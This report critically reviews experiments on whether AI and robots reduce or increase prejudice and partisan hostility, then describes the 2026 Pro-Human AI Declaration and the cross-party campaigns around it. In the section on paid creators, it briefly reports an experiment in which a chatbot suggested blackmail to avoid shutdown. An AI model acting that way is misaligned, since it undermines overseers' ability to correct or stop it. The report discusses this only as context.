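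These results are fragile. A strict correction for testing three measures would require a P value below about 0.017 for each, and none comes close. Even if the true effect is as large as the measured one, a repeat with the same number of people would reach the usual threshold only about half the time. Jackson and colleagues also dropped 75 people who failed questions about what they had read, and people who already believed that robots were taking jobs may have been more likely to misremember the article that denied it. Nobody read a neutral article, so the article denying that robots were taking jobs may have raised prejudice, rather than the other article lowering it.

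Study 3 found a much clearer difference. All participants rated immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation in five roles, such as marrying their child or being their doctor in a high-risk operation. Half the participants also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" in the same roles. That half rated the human outgroups 7.7 points higher on the 100-point scale than the other half did (95% confidence interval about 4 to 11).

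But a robot on the list may make any human look better by comparison. After imagining a robot as a son-in-law, someone may find an immigrant quite acceptable without feeling any shared humanity, and the effect might fade as soon as the robot left the list. Jackson and colleagues could have tested this by giving another group a different unappealing candidate, such as a convicted fraudster. If the fraudster had raised the other ratings just as much, robots would have no special power to unite people.

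Participants also never rated members of their own groups. If the robot improved people's views of their own groups by 7.7 points too, they still favoured their own side as much as before. When Gaertner and colleagues merged teams of students in 1989, they measured the gap between ratings of teammates and outsiders, which is a better measure of bias than ratings of outsiders alone.

Study 4 did measure a racial pay gap. Participants played the treasurer of a futuristic community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members, each shown separately with a photograph and job title. When every member was human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When about a quarter of the members were robots, the gap was $1.29. The reduction of $3.37 is unlikely to be due to chance, though its 95% confidence interval runs from about $0.60 to $6.20. The gap between Asian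 and White workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could easily be due to chance.

This result is the best evidence in the paper because a general rise in ratings can't explain it. But with the robots present, participants also saw fewer human faces, and race was no longer the most obvious difference between members. Ten cartoon animals might have had the same effect. The instructions also described the robots as living and working beside humans with roughly equal status. The experiment may therefore show that machines presented as colleagues bring people together, but that is very different from a campaign that presents them as a threat.

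Jackson and colleagues combined their studies and estimated that reminding people of robots reduced prejudice by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had been reminded of robots would be less prejudiced than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the reminder made no difference. The researchers also report that the effect was about the same size across income and political groups. Combining the studies reduces the role of chance, but it can't correct flaws in their design.

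### Measuring closeness to humanity

Jackson and colleagues designed Studies 5 and 6 to show why robots reduce prejudice. In Study 5, people wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, a time they felt anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted themselves and twelve groups, including immigrants, Muslims, Christians and gay people, into two boxes. The researchers measured panhumanism by counting how many groups people put in the same box as themselves. Those who wrote about robots included one more group on average.

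However, their prejudice did not change. They scored 0.05 points higher than everyone else on the seven-point scale of anxiety about outgroups, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they did not differ on the other two measures either.

Jackson and colleagues nevertheless report that robots reduced prejudice indirectly, through panhumanism. They calculated this indirect effect by multiplying two numbers. Writing about robots added 1.00 group to a person's box, and each extra group went with 0.12 points less anxiety, so

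indirect effect = 1.00 × (−0.12) = −0.12 points.

Only the first number comes from random assignment. The second is a correlation, and it is nearly automatic because a person who puts immigrants and Muslims in their own box has already expressed an attitude towards them. Anything that made people sort more generously would produce such an indirect effect, even if they remained just as reluctant to live next door to those groups. When the overall change is zero, an indirect effect is weak evidence that robots reduced prejudice.

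The researchers suggest that they may have found no overall effect because of sampling error, or because the sorting task was so absorbing that people forgot about robots. In Study 6, they therefore used a simpler measure, in which people chose among six pairs of circles that were labelled "You" and "Humanity" and overlapped to different degrees. They also recruited a more diverse sample, with 222 White, 173 Black and 153 Hispanic participants.

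This time, people who had read about robots chose circles that overlapped by 0.65 of a step more and rated outgroups 5.2 points higher in the five roles from Study 3 (95% confidence interval about 2 to 9). Jackson and colleagues' figures imply that panhumanism explains about two fifths of the improvement in ratings, although they conclude that it fully explains it. Each step of overlap went with a rating 3.16 points higher, so 0.65 of a step would account for about 2.1 of the 5.2 points (0.65 × 3.16).

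The texts may have produced some of the rest. The one about robots said that they might soon marry people and run for office. Participants then rated roles that included these, so they could still have had the comparison from Study 3 in mind. The text also asked them to consider how they might feel about other humans as robots spread, which strongly hinted at the expected answer. The control group read that people differ in whom they want as leaders and doctors, and that the survey would measure those differences. Reading this could make people less generous to outsiders, even without any mention of robots.

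Jackson and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed by race, but their test was imprecise. It could have missed a difference in the effect between White and Black participants of up to 6 points in either direction, which is larger than the overall effect.

No direct replication of these experiments appears to have been published. The nearest follow-up, *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (Wang and Peng, 2023), reports surveys of three Chinese samples of 806, 886 and 981 people. The surveys used an established scale that asks how much people identify with groups such as their country and "all humans everywhere". People with more practical experience of AI identified more with humankind. In the largest sample, the link remained after adjustment for education, time spent abroad and perceived threats from AI.

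Wang and Peng subtracted each person's identification with Chinese people from their identification with all humans, so a person could score higher just by identifying less with Chinese people. The surveys also can't show that using AI caused the feeling, and they predate the widespread use of chatbots. If the finding holds, it is a problem for campaigners, because it links closeness to humanity with using AI, and Annenberg found that Americans who use AI heavily are less pessimistic about it.

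### Evidence that automation turns people against outsiders

Several larger sets of studies support the more pessimistic forecast. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, ran 12 studies with 31,581 people. Seven of the studies used existing US and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation did more harm to workers also tended to think worse of immigrants, even after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and worries about other threats to jobs, such as inflation and companies moving work abroad.

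This is the opposite of the correlation in Jackson and colleagues' Study 1, and the evidence for it is much broader. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz traced the link to two kinds of perceived threat. People who worried about automation saw immigrants as competitors for jobs and benefits (realistic threat) and as a danger to American values (symbolic threat).

The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes the researchers' last study, an experiment. Participants decided what percentage of various kinds of workers a company should lay off to cut costs. Some read that the company was restructuring, and others read that it was adopting technology to do work that humans currently did. Those who read about technology chose to lay off a larger share of the immigrants.

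That may be discrimination, but participants might also have assumed that immigrants do more of the routine work that machines can take over. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by telling all participants that immigrants and other workers did identical jobs.

Robots also seem to make some people less helpful. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports eight studies that linked feeling threatened by robots to less willingness to help others. One study measured behaviour by asking 161 people to write letters of encouragement to someone in need. In several others, the researchers traced the effect to collective anxiety.

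The largest of the eight studies covers 27,901 Europeans in 28 countries, but its measure of generosity is a national score, so all 1,004 French respondents have the same value, 33. The score correlates much more strongly with national wealth (0.81 with log GDP) than with fear of robots (−0.06 or −0.13, depending on how the researchers measured fear). In effect, the study compares only 28 countries, and people in the poorer ones give less and worry more.

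A smaller experiment by Xu, Zhang and Yu matters more here because it reused the news-article method from Jackson and colleagues' Study 2. Among 400 people, a stronger sense of threat from robots reduced willingness to help members of an outgroup, but not members of the participants' own group. If robots had made people think of everyone as fellow humans, willingness to help outsiders should have risen. The experiment is the closest thing to a strict replication of Study 2, and its result went in the opposite direction, although it asked about helping while Jackson and colleagues asked about anxiety and neighbours.

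Some experiments found no effect in either direction. In three studies, Baobao Zhang, who also ran the 2018 survey with Allan Dafoe, gave people information about job losses from automation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that even participants who saw evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs kept their views on immigration and trade. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), the information also did not increase support for preparing workers for future disruption. Zhang's null results count against both theories, though they concern policy views, which may be harder to change than a rating on a slider.

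### Why the results conflict

Jackson and colleagues also gathered data on 37 countries, which did not match their experimental results. The countries that automated fastest over 42 years had larger increases in prejudice, partly because unemployment had risen. They suggest that the effect of automation depends on how people picture it. A humanoid robot on a factory floor looks like a member of a rival group, while a self-checkout till looks like economic change, which leaves humans competing with each other. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* argues that if employers quietly leave posts unfilled, nobody sees a machine take the job, and people look for someone else to blame.

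This explanation fits the difference between the results from the laboratory and those from the 37 countries. It doesn't account for why Xu, Zhang and Yu got the opposite result with the same kind of news article, since readers in both experiments should have pictured similar robots. It is also hard to apply to today's AI, which mostly has no body but holds conversations and often has a name. One person could see a chatbot as a rival, while another sees it as a tool like a self-checkout till. Researchers could test the explanation by telling all participants about the same job losses, but attributing them to humanoid robots for some participants and to office software for others.

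Jackson and colleagues also suggest that automation may reduce prejudice only if people know that machines are causing unemployment. The layoff experiment is evidence against this, because participants knew that technology was the reason for the cuts and still chose to dismiss more immigrants.

People may know that machines are to blame and still prefer to act against other people. Nicole Wu (2023) argues that Americans see new technology as good on the whole, so when it threatens jobs, they try to protect workers in other ways, at the expense of outsiders. *Misattributed blame* (2021) makes a related argument. In a national survey of the 2016 election, workers whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more opposed to free trade and immigration, although the threat came from technology. Americans' favorable view of technology may not have lasted. By 2026, most thought AI was developing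 too fast, and people who dislike a technology have less reason to blame someone else for its effects.

The studies also differ in whether treating someone well requires a sacrifice. Rating an immigrant as an acceptable doctor requires none, but in a layoff one worker can keep a job only if another loses one, and helping a stranger takes time. Most of the encouraging results come from ratings, while most of the discouraging ones come from decisions about jobs, borders or help. The bonus experiment is a partial exception because participants had a fixed budget, but they were sharing out extra money and had nothing of their own to lose. If the need for sacrifice explains the different results, a species-level appeal might make people speak more warmly of their opponents but still fight with them over who pays for retraining.

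Even in a game, being on the same team may matter more to people than being human. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, participants played in teams that each included humans and robots. They preferred humans to robots in general, but typically favoured robots on their own team over humans on the other. Similarly, under the national-security frame, Americans might see American AI as on their side and Chinese engineers as opponents.

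The COVID-19 pandemic was a real example of a nonhuman threat to everyone. *Perceptions of the Targets and Sources of COVID-19 Threat* reports that people who identified more with humankind were more inclined to see the danger as extending to wider groups. But they were no less inclined than others to locate the source of the danger in groups more distant from their own.

### When machines seem to think and feel

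Most of this research is about robots that take jobs. Newer experiments are about machines that seem to have minds, which is closer to people's experience of chatbots. These experiments complicate appeals to human dignity, because people's idea of what is special about humans may change as AI improves.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this question with 920 Chinese participants. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, the capacity to think, plan and act. Another read that robots were still primitive, with examples such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and a control group read nothing. All three groups then rated whether abilities such as planning and communication were more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7). The average rating was 4.65 in the group that read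 about capable robots, 5.01 in the control group and 5.20 in the group that read about primitive robots.

In the second experiment, people also rated capacities for feeling, such as emotion and desire. These scored above 6 however capable the machines were. People seem to respond to clever machines by giving up some of their claim to thinking but keeping their claim to feeling. But the ratings for feeling were already near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise.

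The researchers explain the shift by saying that people felt the boundary between humans and machines had blurred, and so redrew it somewhere else. Their figures support this only in part. The sense of a blurred boundary accounts for about a fifth of the effect in the second experiment, but in the third, making the boundary seem more blurred lowered the ratings slightly. A simpler explanation is the wording of the question. Participants were asked whether planning is more essential for humans or for robots, and someone who has just learned that ChatGPT plans well may move towards "robots" without thinking that planning is any less essential for humans.

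If the shift is real, a campaign that celebrates human reason could lose its appeal with each new model. A campaign about love or grief would last longer, but only until machines seemed to have feelings too. Kim and McGill (2024) studied that case in *AI-induced dehumanization*. They expected that a machine with apparent emotions would seem more human, and that people would then seem more like machines.

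In one experiment, 280 people read an article about AI that ended by describing either AI's impressive ability to respond to emotions or its failure to understand them. They then rated a typical stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a fully developed human. Readers of the first version rated the stranger 78, and readers of the second 83. In another experiment, people watched a robot either dance or run an obstacle course. Those who saw it dance were more willing to give factory workers meal-replacement shakes and tiny capsule bedrooms. Dancing suggests feelings, and participants attributed more of a mind to the robot when it danced.

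Jackson and colleagues expected humanlike robots to increase human solidarity the most, because such robots resemble a rival group. Kim and McGill's results could count against the idea that machines unite people, because they suggest that when the resemblance includes emotion, it can lead people to value other people less.

Kim and McGill also found that the effect could reverse. They showed 451 people either the dancing robot or the athletic one, and told half of each group that it could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Participants then rated people in general on a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant seeing them as less human. When the robot had ordinary powers, participants rated people 3.32 after seeing the dancing robot and 2.99 after seeing the athletic one. When it had superhuman vision, the ratings were 2.83 and 3.16, so participants saw people as more human after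 seeing the robot that seemed to have feelings but was plainly unlike us than after seeing the athletic one.

That evidence suggests a campaigner should describe superintelligence as alien rather than humanlike, but superhuman vision made no reliable difference with the athletic robot, and its average effect across both robots could be due to chance. Every participant saw a robot before judging humanity, so it is unclear whether the alien machine raised people's view of humanity above its usual level. Even if it did, people can recognise that strangers have feelings without trusting them as political allies.

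*A moral Turing test* suggests that, with current language models, simply sorting authors into "human" and "AI" can make people favour humans, and that this favouritism could help to explain why people are biased against moral judgements they believe an AI wrote. That would make AI an outgroup in the psychological sense. The common ingroup model also requires that people who favour humans over machines start to favour all humans equally.

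### Hostility between parties

None of these experiments on threatening or competing machines reports whether Democrats and Republicans came to dislike each other less. Jackson and colleagues defined outgroups by race, religion, sexual orientation and immigration. Their sorting task also included left-wing and right-wing extremists, but they published only the total number of groups that people placed with themselves. They found a similar effect across political groups, which means that people of different politics responded alike to those outgroups, but this doesn't show how they felt towards each other.

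The results may not carry over to political parties. Many people are ashamed of racial prejudice and welcome a reason to seem fair, but disliking the other party is socially acceptable and, to some, a sign of good values. People can also blame others for their politics in a way they can't for their race. However, people express party hostility so openly that there is more of it to reduce.

Psychologists have applied the common ingroup model to political parties, with nationality rather than species as the shared identity. *Can Democrats and Republicans like each other?* argues that the two sides could see each other more favorably if they thought of themselves as Americans, but warns that strong national identity is also associated with authoritarianism and intolerance. According to its full title, the answer depends on how people define "American". The same problem could arise with "human"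 if some members of a coalition define it by the soul and others by the capacity to suffer.

The best experimental evidence on how members of each party respond to automation comes from Wu, and it is discouraging for the hope that machines will unite people. Reminders that technology displaces workers made Republicans more likely to demand tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to support higher tariffs. Both parties tried to protect American workers, but with different policies aimed at different groups of outsiders. The reminders were about jobs, so a warning about extinction or losing control of AI might not have this effect.

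A proper test would randomly assign Democrats and Republicans to read a species-level warning about AI, an equally alarming warning about something else, or nothing. It would measure their feelings towards both parties, to distinguish a smaller gap between the two from a general rise in warmth, and repeat the measurement some weeks later. To detect an effect as large as Jackson and colleagues' average, researchers would need about 230 people in each group, and several times as many if the effect on party hostility is half that size. They should also ask people to give something up, for instance by choosing whether to share a donation with a group from the other party.

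Research on current AI has instead studied whether machines can improve relations between groups of people. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) examines whether a chatbot can make people more helpful to immigrants by stressing a common identity. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that contact with AI reduced hostility between the parties. A campaign that casts machines as humanity's opponent would have to do without that kind of help. Researchers could compare the two approaches by adding a group that talks to a chatbot to an experiment that tests the campaign's message.

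## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the groups around it

Psychologists have not yet tested whether a threat from machines reduces hostility between Democrats and Republicans, but some prominent people on both sides have tried to work together against it. Their most ambitious attempt is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 4 March 2026. It shows what leaders with opposing politics could agree on once they were in the same room, but not whether their followers would agree.

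### A private meeting without the AI companies

The drafting took several workshops, including a trial meeting in Manhattan, before the coalition met in New Orleans to approve the text. Nguyen reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) that about 90 people came, and that none knew who else would be there until they walked in. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but the document is dated 26 to 28 January. The participants met under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

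The workshop page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* names about a hundred people, including the event's staff. Some worked for the conservative Heritage Foundation, others for the American Civil Liberties Union, the Progressive Democrats of America or the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Many already worked on AI risk for a living, and a dozen worked for the Future of Life Institute. The group was politically mixed but had much more in common on AI than a random sample of Americans would.

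In 2017, more than 100 leading figures in technology came to the institute's conference at Asilomar in California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the 23 principles it produced. This time the institute invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such discussions because of their size and funding. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier. It also gave the participants a human opponent, so it is hard to tell whether a sense of common humanity or a shared dislike of Silicon Valley united them.

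The least popular position in the declaration had the support of 94% of the 90 people present, so about five dissented. But the figure covers only positions that made it into the text, and the drafters may have dropped more divisive ones. Voters were less united, with 70% agreeing with the clause against legal personhood for AI in the institute's accompanying poll.

The participants gave different reasons for cooperating. Javorsky kept hearing from them that if they got AI wrong, they would lose the chance to argue about everything else. This is the kind of shared threat that Sherif thought could bring hostile groups together. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, who helped with the drafting but missed the meeting, described something closer to a bargain. She said her union could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself, but legislators would be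 nervous if it arrived with other unions, religious groups and some of its usual opponents. A bargain like this works even if the partners don't come to like each other any more than before.

### Who signed

The conservative signatories included Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Institute for Family Studies, according to the institute's press release (Hardin, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, 2026). Those on the left included Susan Rice, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the Progressive Democrats of America. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the teachers also signed, as did the Congress of Christian Leaders and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. The scientists included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

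The left seems to have brought more organisations with large memberships, while several of the best-known conservatives are media figures with audiences. A union can use its staff, dues and local branches in a campaign, whereas a media figure relies on an audience that can stop listening. A famous name can also suggest more support than there is. Nguyen's article at first listed the AFL-CIO as a signatory, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, but was later corrected because only the federation's technology institute, a separate body, had signed.

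The Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union attended but may not have signed. Neither is among the 42 organisations whose logos appear on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The alliance was also less new than it looked. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson signed both the declaration and the institute's earlier call to prohibit superintelligence.

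### Counting and sorting the principles

The published declaration has 33 principles, grouped into five themes of six or seven each. The institute's press release also gives 33, but Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34. The extra one may come from the workshop version, which lists a clause on honesty about AI's capabilities twice.

The strongest species-level language is in the preamble, where the institute describes a "race to replace" in which machines take over from humans first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs. But only the institute put its name to the preamble. The signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles that follow, so signing doesn't mean that Rice or Bannon accepts the institute's account of where AI is heading, or even every clause of the principles.

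The declaration's themes mix appeals to humanity with older political concerns. Sorting the clauses by what they would protect separates the two more clearly, although several could fit in more than one row.

| What the clauses would protect | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over powerful AI | 6 | An off switch; no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe |
| Humans' distinct place | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; no replacing family, friends or faith communities |
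| Economic and political power | 6 | No monopolies; no bailouts; no undue influence over regulators |
| Children and mental health | 4 | No exploiting children's emotional attachment; tests for suicide risk |
| Liberty and privacy | 4 | Free speech and religious practice; control over personal data |
| Accountability | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

By this count, about a third of the clauses distinguish between humans and machines. With small changes, most of the other 21 could appear in a charter for social media companies. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could support nearly all of them.

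The declaration also includes some clauses meant to suit several partners at once. It objects that monopolies "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship". A progressive who wants to break up large companies can agree with the first complaint, and a conservative who admires small businesses can agree with the last. Parents' groups got two clauses on childhood, and churches got protection for religious practice and faith communities.

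Trade unions got less from the declaration. The institute warns in the preamble that machines will replace people in most jobs, but no clause protects jobs or wages. The closest provisions are a promise to share prosperity "broadly" and a demand for democratic support before AI transforms work. This may be why the AFL-CIO's technology institute added its own statement asking for stronger collective bargaining.

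Even "human control" can mean different things. The off-switch clause would let "human operators" shut a system down, and those operators would normally work for the company that runs it. That might satisfy someone who fears a rogue machine, but someone who fears the company would look instead to the clauses on monopolies and independent oversight.

### What the text leaves open

The declaration makes many demands but provides almost no means of enforcing them. It names no regulator, law or deadline. Superintelligence would stay prohibited until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it was safe and "strong public buy-in", but the declaration does not specify who would judge either condition. Either a referendum or an opinion poll could count as buy-in. The call for criminal penalties is more concrete, but it would apply only to executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at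 children or for "catastrophic harm", which the declaration does not define.

The declaration also doesn't mention taxes. A progressive could read "shared broadly" to mean a tax on AI profits that funds a basic income, and a conservative could take it to mean cheaper goods and more small businesses. Both could sign, but they would disagree once Congress had to decide how to fund a policy.

The declaration also doesn't mention China. It would ban a race to superintelligence but doesn't explain what the United States should do if another country kept racing. The institute's critics attack this gap. Dawn reports that figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of a "doomerism" that would slow innovation and cede ground to China.

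Not all the points the participants agreed on were included in full in the final text. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*, told Nguyen that the participants quickly agreed AI alone should not run autonomous lethal weapons, but the only weapons the published text mentions are weapons of mass destruction. Other clauses will be hard to apply. One opposes designing AI that can "autonomously self-improve". Amodei said in September that AI systems were increasingly building their successors, and whether that breaks the rule depends on how much human help a system can have and still count as autonomous.

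A declaration usually has to be vague to attract such a wide range of signers. The vagueness lets the partners postpone their arguments, but it also makes the declaration weak evidence that they would support the same bill.

### What signatures show about voters

After the launch, the campaign group Ekō collected signatures for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on a petition page that opens with "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and objects to risking everything "just to make the rich even more filthy rich". Another version, *Pro Human Declaration*, has a target of one million supporters and accuses technology billionaires of "infiltrating the highest levels of government". The institute's preamble names no billionaires. People who sign through Ekō are therefore responding largely to a message about corporate power, and some Trump voters might read the line about government as an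 attack on his administration.

Ekō claims too much when it says that such support would give legislators "a political mandate". Anyone aged 16 or over can sign, in any country, and Ekō's director puts its worldwide membership at 23 million. About 4% of those existing members could supply a million signatures without Ekō recruiting anyone new.

A separate statement led by online creators, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The creators advertise more than 300 million combined subscribers, but someone who subscribes to several of the channels may be counted more than once, and subscribers to a science channel don't necessarily share its politics. In mid-September, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) reported support on a much larger scale than the declaration's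 list of leaders. Even with millions of signatures, we can't tell how many signers are American voters, how many belong to each party, or whether any would change their vote.

Signatures have some uses. Team Human asks for a postcode so it can send each signature to the signer's representative, who may take more notice of 5,000 names from the district than of a national poll. Organisers can also use the list of signers to call people later. When Bannon and Rice sign the same statement, each risks annoying their own side, which suggests that they care about the issue or expect their followers to accept it. To find out whether their followers do accept it, researchers would have to survey people who haven't signed.

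### Organising across the parties

The first attempt to turn this alliance into a grassroots group did not last. In March 2026, dozens of people met in a New York church hall under the name Humans First. Joe Allen represented Trump's supporters, and one of the organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, was known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks attacked the group online as "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

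A month later, Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", as the Washington Examiner reported in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who had helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the newspaper that the joint venture had sounded good in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because the left and right use different language and work in different ways.

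Another possible reason is that Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, so a conservative group was more likely to get a hearing. A further possibility is that Humans First had an image problem on the right, since it had grown out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Some Trump allies suspected it was an "astroturf" group, a wealthy donor's campaign disguised as a grassroots one. Kremer replied that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and was already independent when she joined.

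The split did not end the agreement on policy. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release, a demand close to the declaration's clause on independent oversight. Left and right may find it easier to make similar demands from separate organisations than to share one. Even so, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that Bannon, Bernie Sanders and the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon were about to appear together at a "pro-human" event.

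Humans in Control is still trying to build a single organisation for both sides. Vael Gates, who took part in the New Orleans workshop, founded it in January 2026. The group wants the winner of the 2028 presidential election to take executive action on AI early in 2029, and in the long term it wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. Paid staff train volunteers, who recruit and lead their own teams. The group is concentrating on states that vote early in the presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates of both parties before the candidates settle on their positions.

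Humans in Control has had modest results so far. By its own account, it has formed some volunteer teams and run presentations in several states. It is too early to judge whether the volunteers will stay or whether their teams can continue without close direction from staff. The group's links lean left. Jon Warnow, who took over as director in August, co-founded the climate group 350.org. In October, Humans in Control was a partner in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, along with the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and 15 other groups, none of them a well-known conservative organisation. A Republican who looked up the walkout could easily conclude that this was another progressive campaign.

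The founder of Sapiens First, who came from the animal-rights movement, argues that broad coalitions need partners who are ideologically uncomfortable with each other. The founder's example is Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who was willing to work with far-right nationalists against Vladimir Putin. Those contacts damaged Navalny's reputation among liberals for years, which also shows the risk of such alliances. The group's demand for AI "by the people, for the people" concerns power among humans more than a conflict with machines. Sapiens First does not appear to have published any membership figures or results.

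The Pro-Human AI Coalition is larger, with more than 50 member organisations on four continents, but it is a network of professionals. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, co-founded it, and members include the Atlantic Council and a research group at Oxford. The coalition's members coordinate policy, design AI systems and work with countries other than the United States and China. A group like this can draft the details that the declaration lacks, but it does not add voter support.

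### Paying creators to carry the message

Campaigners have also funded creators who already have an audience. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in the San Francisco Bay Area, supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about novels. At least 60% of what they posted during the programme had to be about AI's effects on society, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. These posts could cover everyday subjects such as automation at work as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar scheme and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it.

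Campaign groups can reach many more people by paying other YouTube channels to make videos than by posting on their own. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million. But the audience may not hear a consistent message. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told a newspaper that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

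Creators also learn that alarm attracts viewers. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and few people watched it. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, the video reached 10 million views. View counts don't measure whether people came away more worried or better informed. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to watch a sponsored video or an unrelated one, then questioning them some weeks later.

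### A mass movement or a campaign by experts

People who see superintelligence as dangerous disagree about whether to build a popular movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who led Humans First's work with the left, argues that a cause can match the industry's money only by joining forces with groups that have power of their own. On this view, protests about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres will draw the crowds, and the same unaccountable companies are behind both those grievances and the risk of extinction. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, agrees that the movement has to take "side roads". A protest about superintelligence outside Anthropic's office in March gives them some support, since at most a couple of hundred people came.

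The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a movement would become an "omnicause", a campaign that takes on so many issues that it neglects the risk of extinction. Measures that attract supporters, such as a halt to new data centres, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Leicht thinks the cause's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's mild support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

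McCoy replies that Congress will pass something on AI anyway, and whoever has organised will shape it. That is probably true of legislation in general, but it does not answer Leicht's worry about what the organised groups would ask for. The declaration offers some evidence for each of them. Its partners accepted a clause against superintelligence alongside their own concerns, so a broad coalition need not drop the issue. But signing a list of 33 principles did not require them to give anything up. The coalition would face a harder test if legislators offered the parents' groups a strong child-safety law in return for dropping the superintelligence clause.

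A mass movement could also become tied to one party. In September, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who founded 350.org with Warnow and others, urged Democrats to campaign against AI as defenders of human intelligence (McKibben, *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse*, 2026). Humans First has already moved toward the Republicans. If each party acquires its own "pro-human" movement, the phrase may become a partisan cue, and voters may ask which party is using it before they consider the policy.

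Shared words can also hide disagreement. In *The AI Factions* (2026), a guide for political organisers, Kate Gage divides the people fighting over AI into six camps. One camp uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, while another uses it to mean preventing discrimination. The camp she calls AI Populists cares mainly about who holds power. It treats job losses and deepfakes both as real problems and as a way to recruit people for a larger fight against concentrated wealth.

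In an essay for ZNetwork, Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry, who study technology and society, argue that officials and companies use the label "anti-tech extremism" to lump together a novelist suing over copyright, a teacher who doubts that chatbots help pupils and a town short of water because of a data centre. Once all three are treated as suspect, nobody has to answer their separate complaints. Hillman and Couldry are criticising the movement's opponents, but a friendly label can cause a similar problem. The novelist and the town could both join a "pro-human" coalition, but none of its 33 principles addresses copyright or water.

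## What left, right and religious speakers mean by defending humanity

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at a Washington conference on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI. The Future of Life Institute hosted the conference, according to AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026). *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that both men warned of catastrophe and attacked AI billionaires. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, but Bannon preferred an executive order from Trump because "the legislation's going to be enormously complicated and take a while".

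An executive order would be quicker, but the next president could cancel it, and until then it would give more power to Trump, whom Sanders opposes. The headline of Spokane Public Radio's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) presents Bannon as siding against Trump, yet his remedy depends on Trump. Speakers on the right, on the left and in the Catholic Church use similar words about humanity, but they differ just as much over what they want to protect.

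### Faith, family and digital borders

Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, made one of the fullest right-wing cases against superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. Republican senators and Trump administration staff attend these conferences. Miller had noticed that many people find extinction too speculative to worry about, so he discussed it briefly and spent most of the talk arguing that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived.

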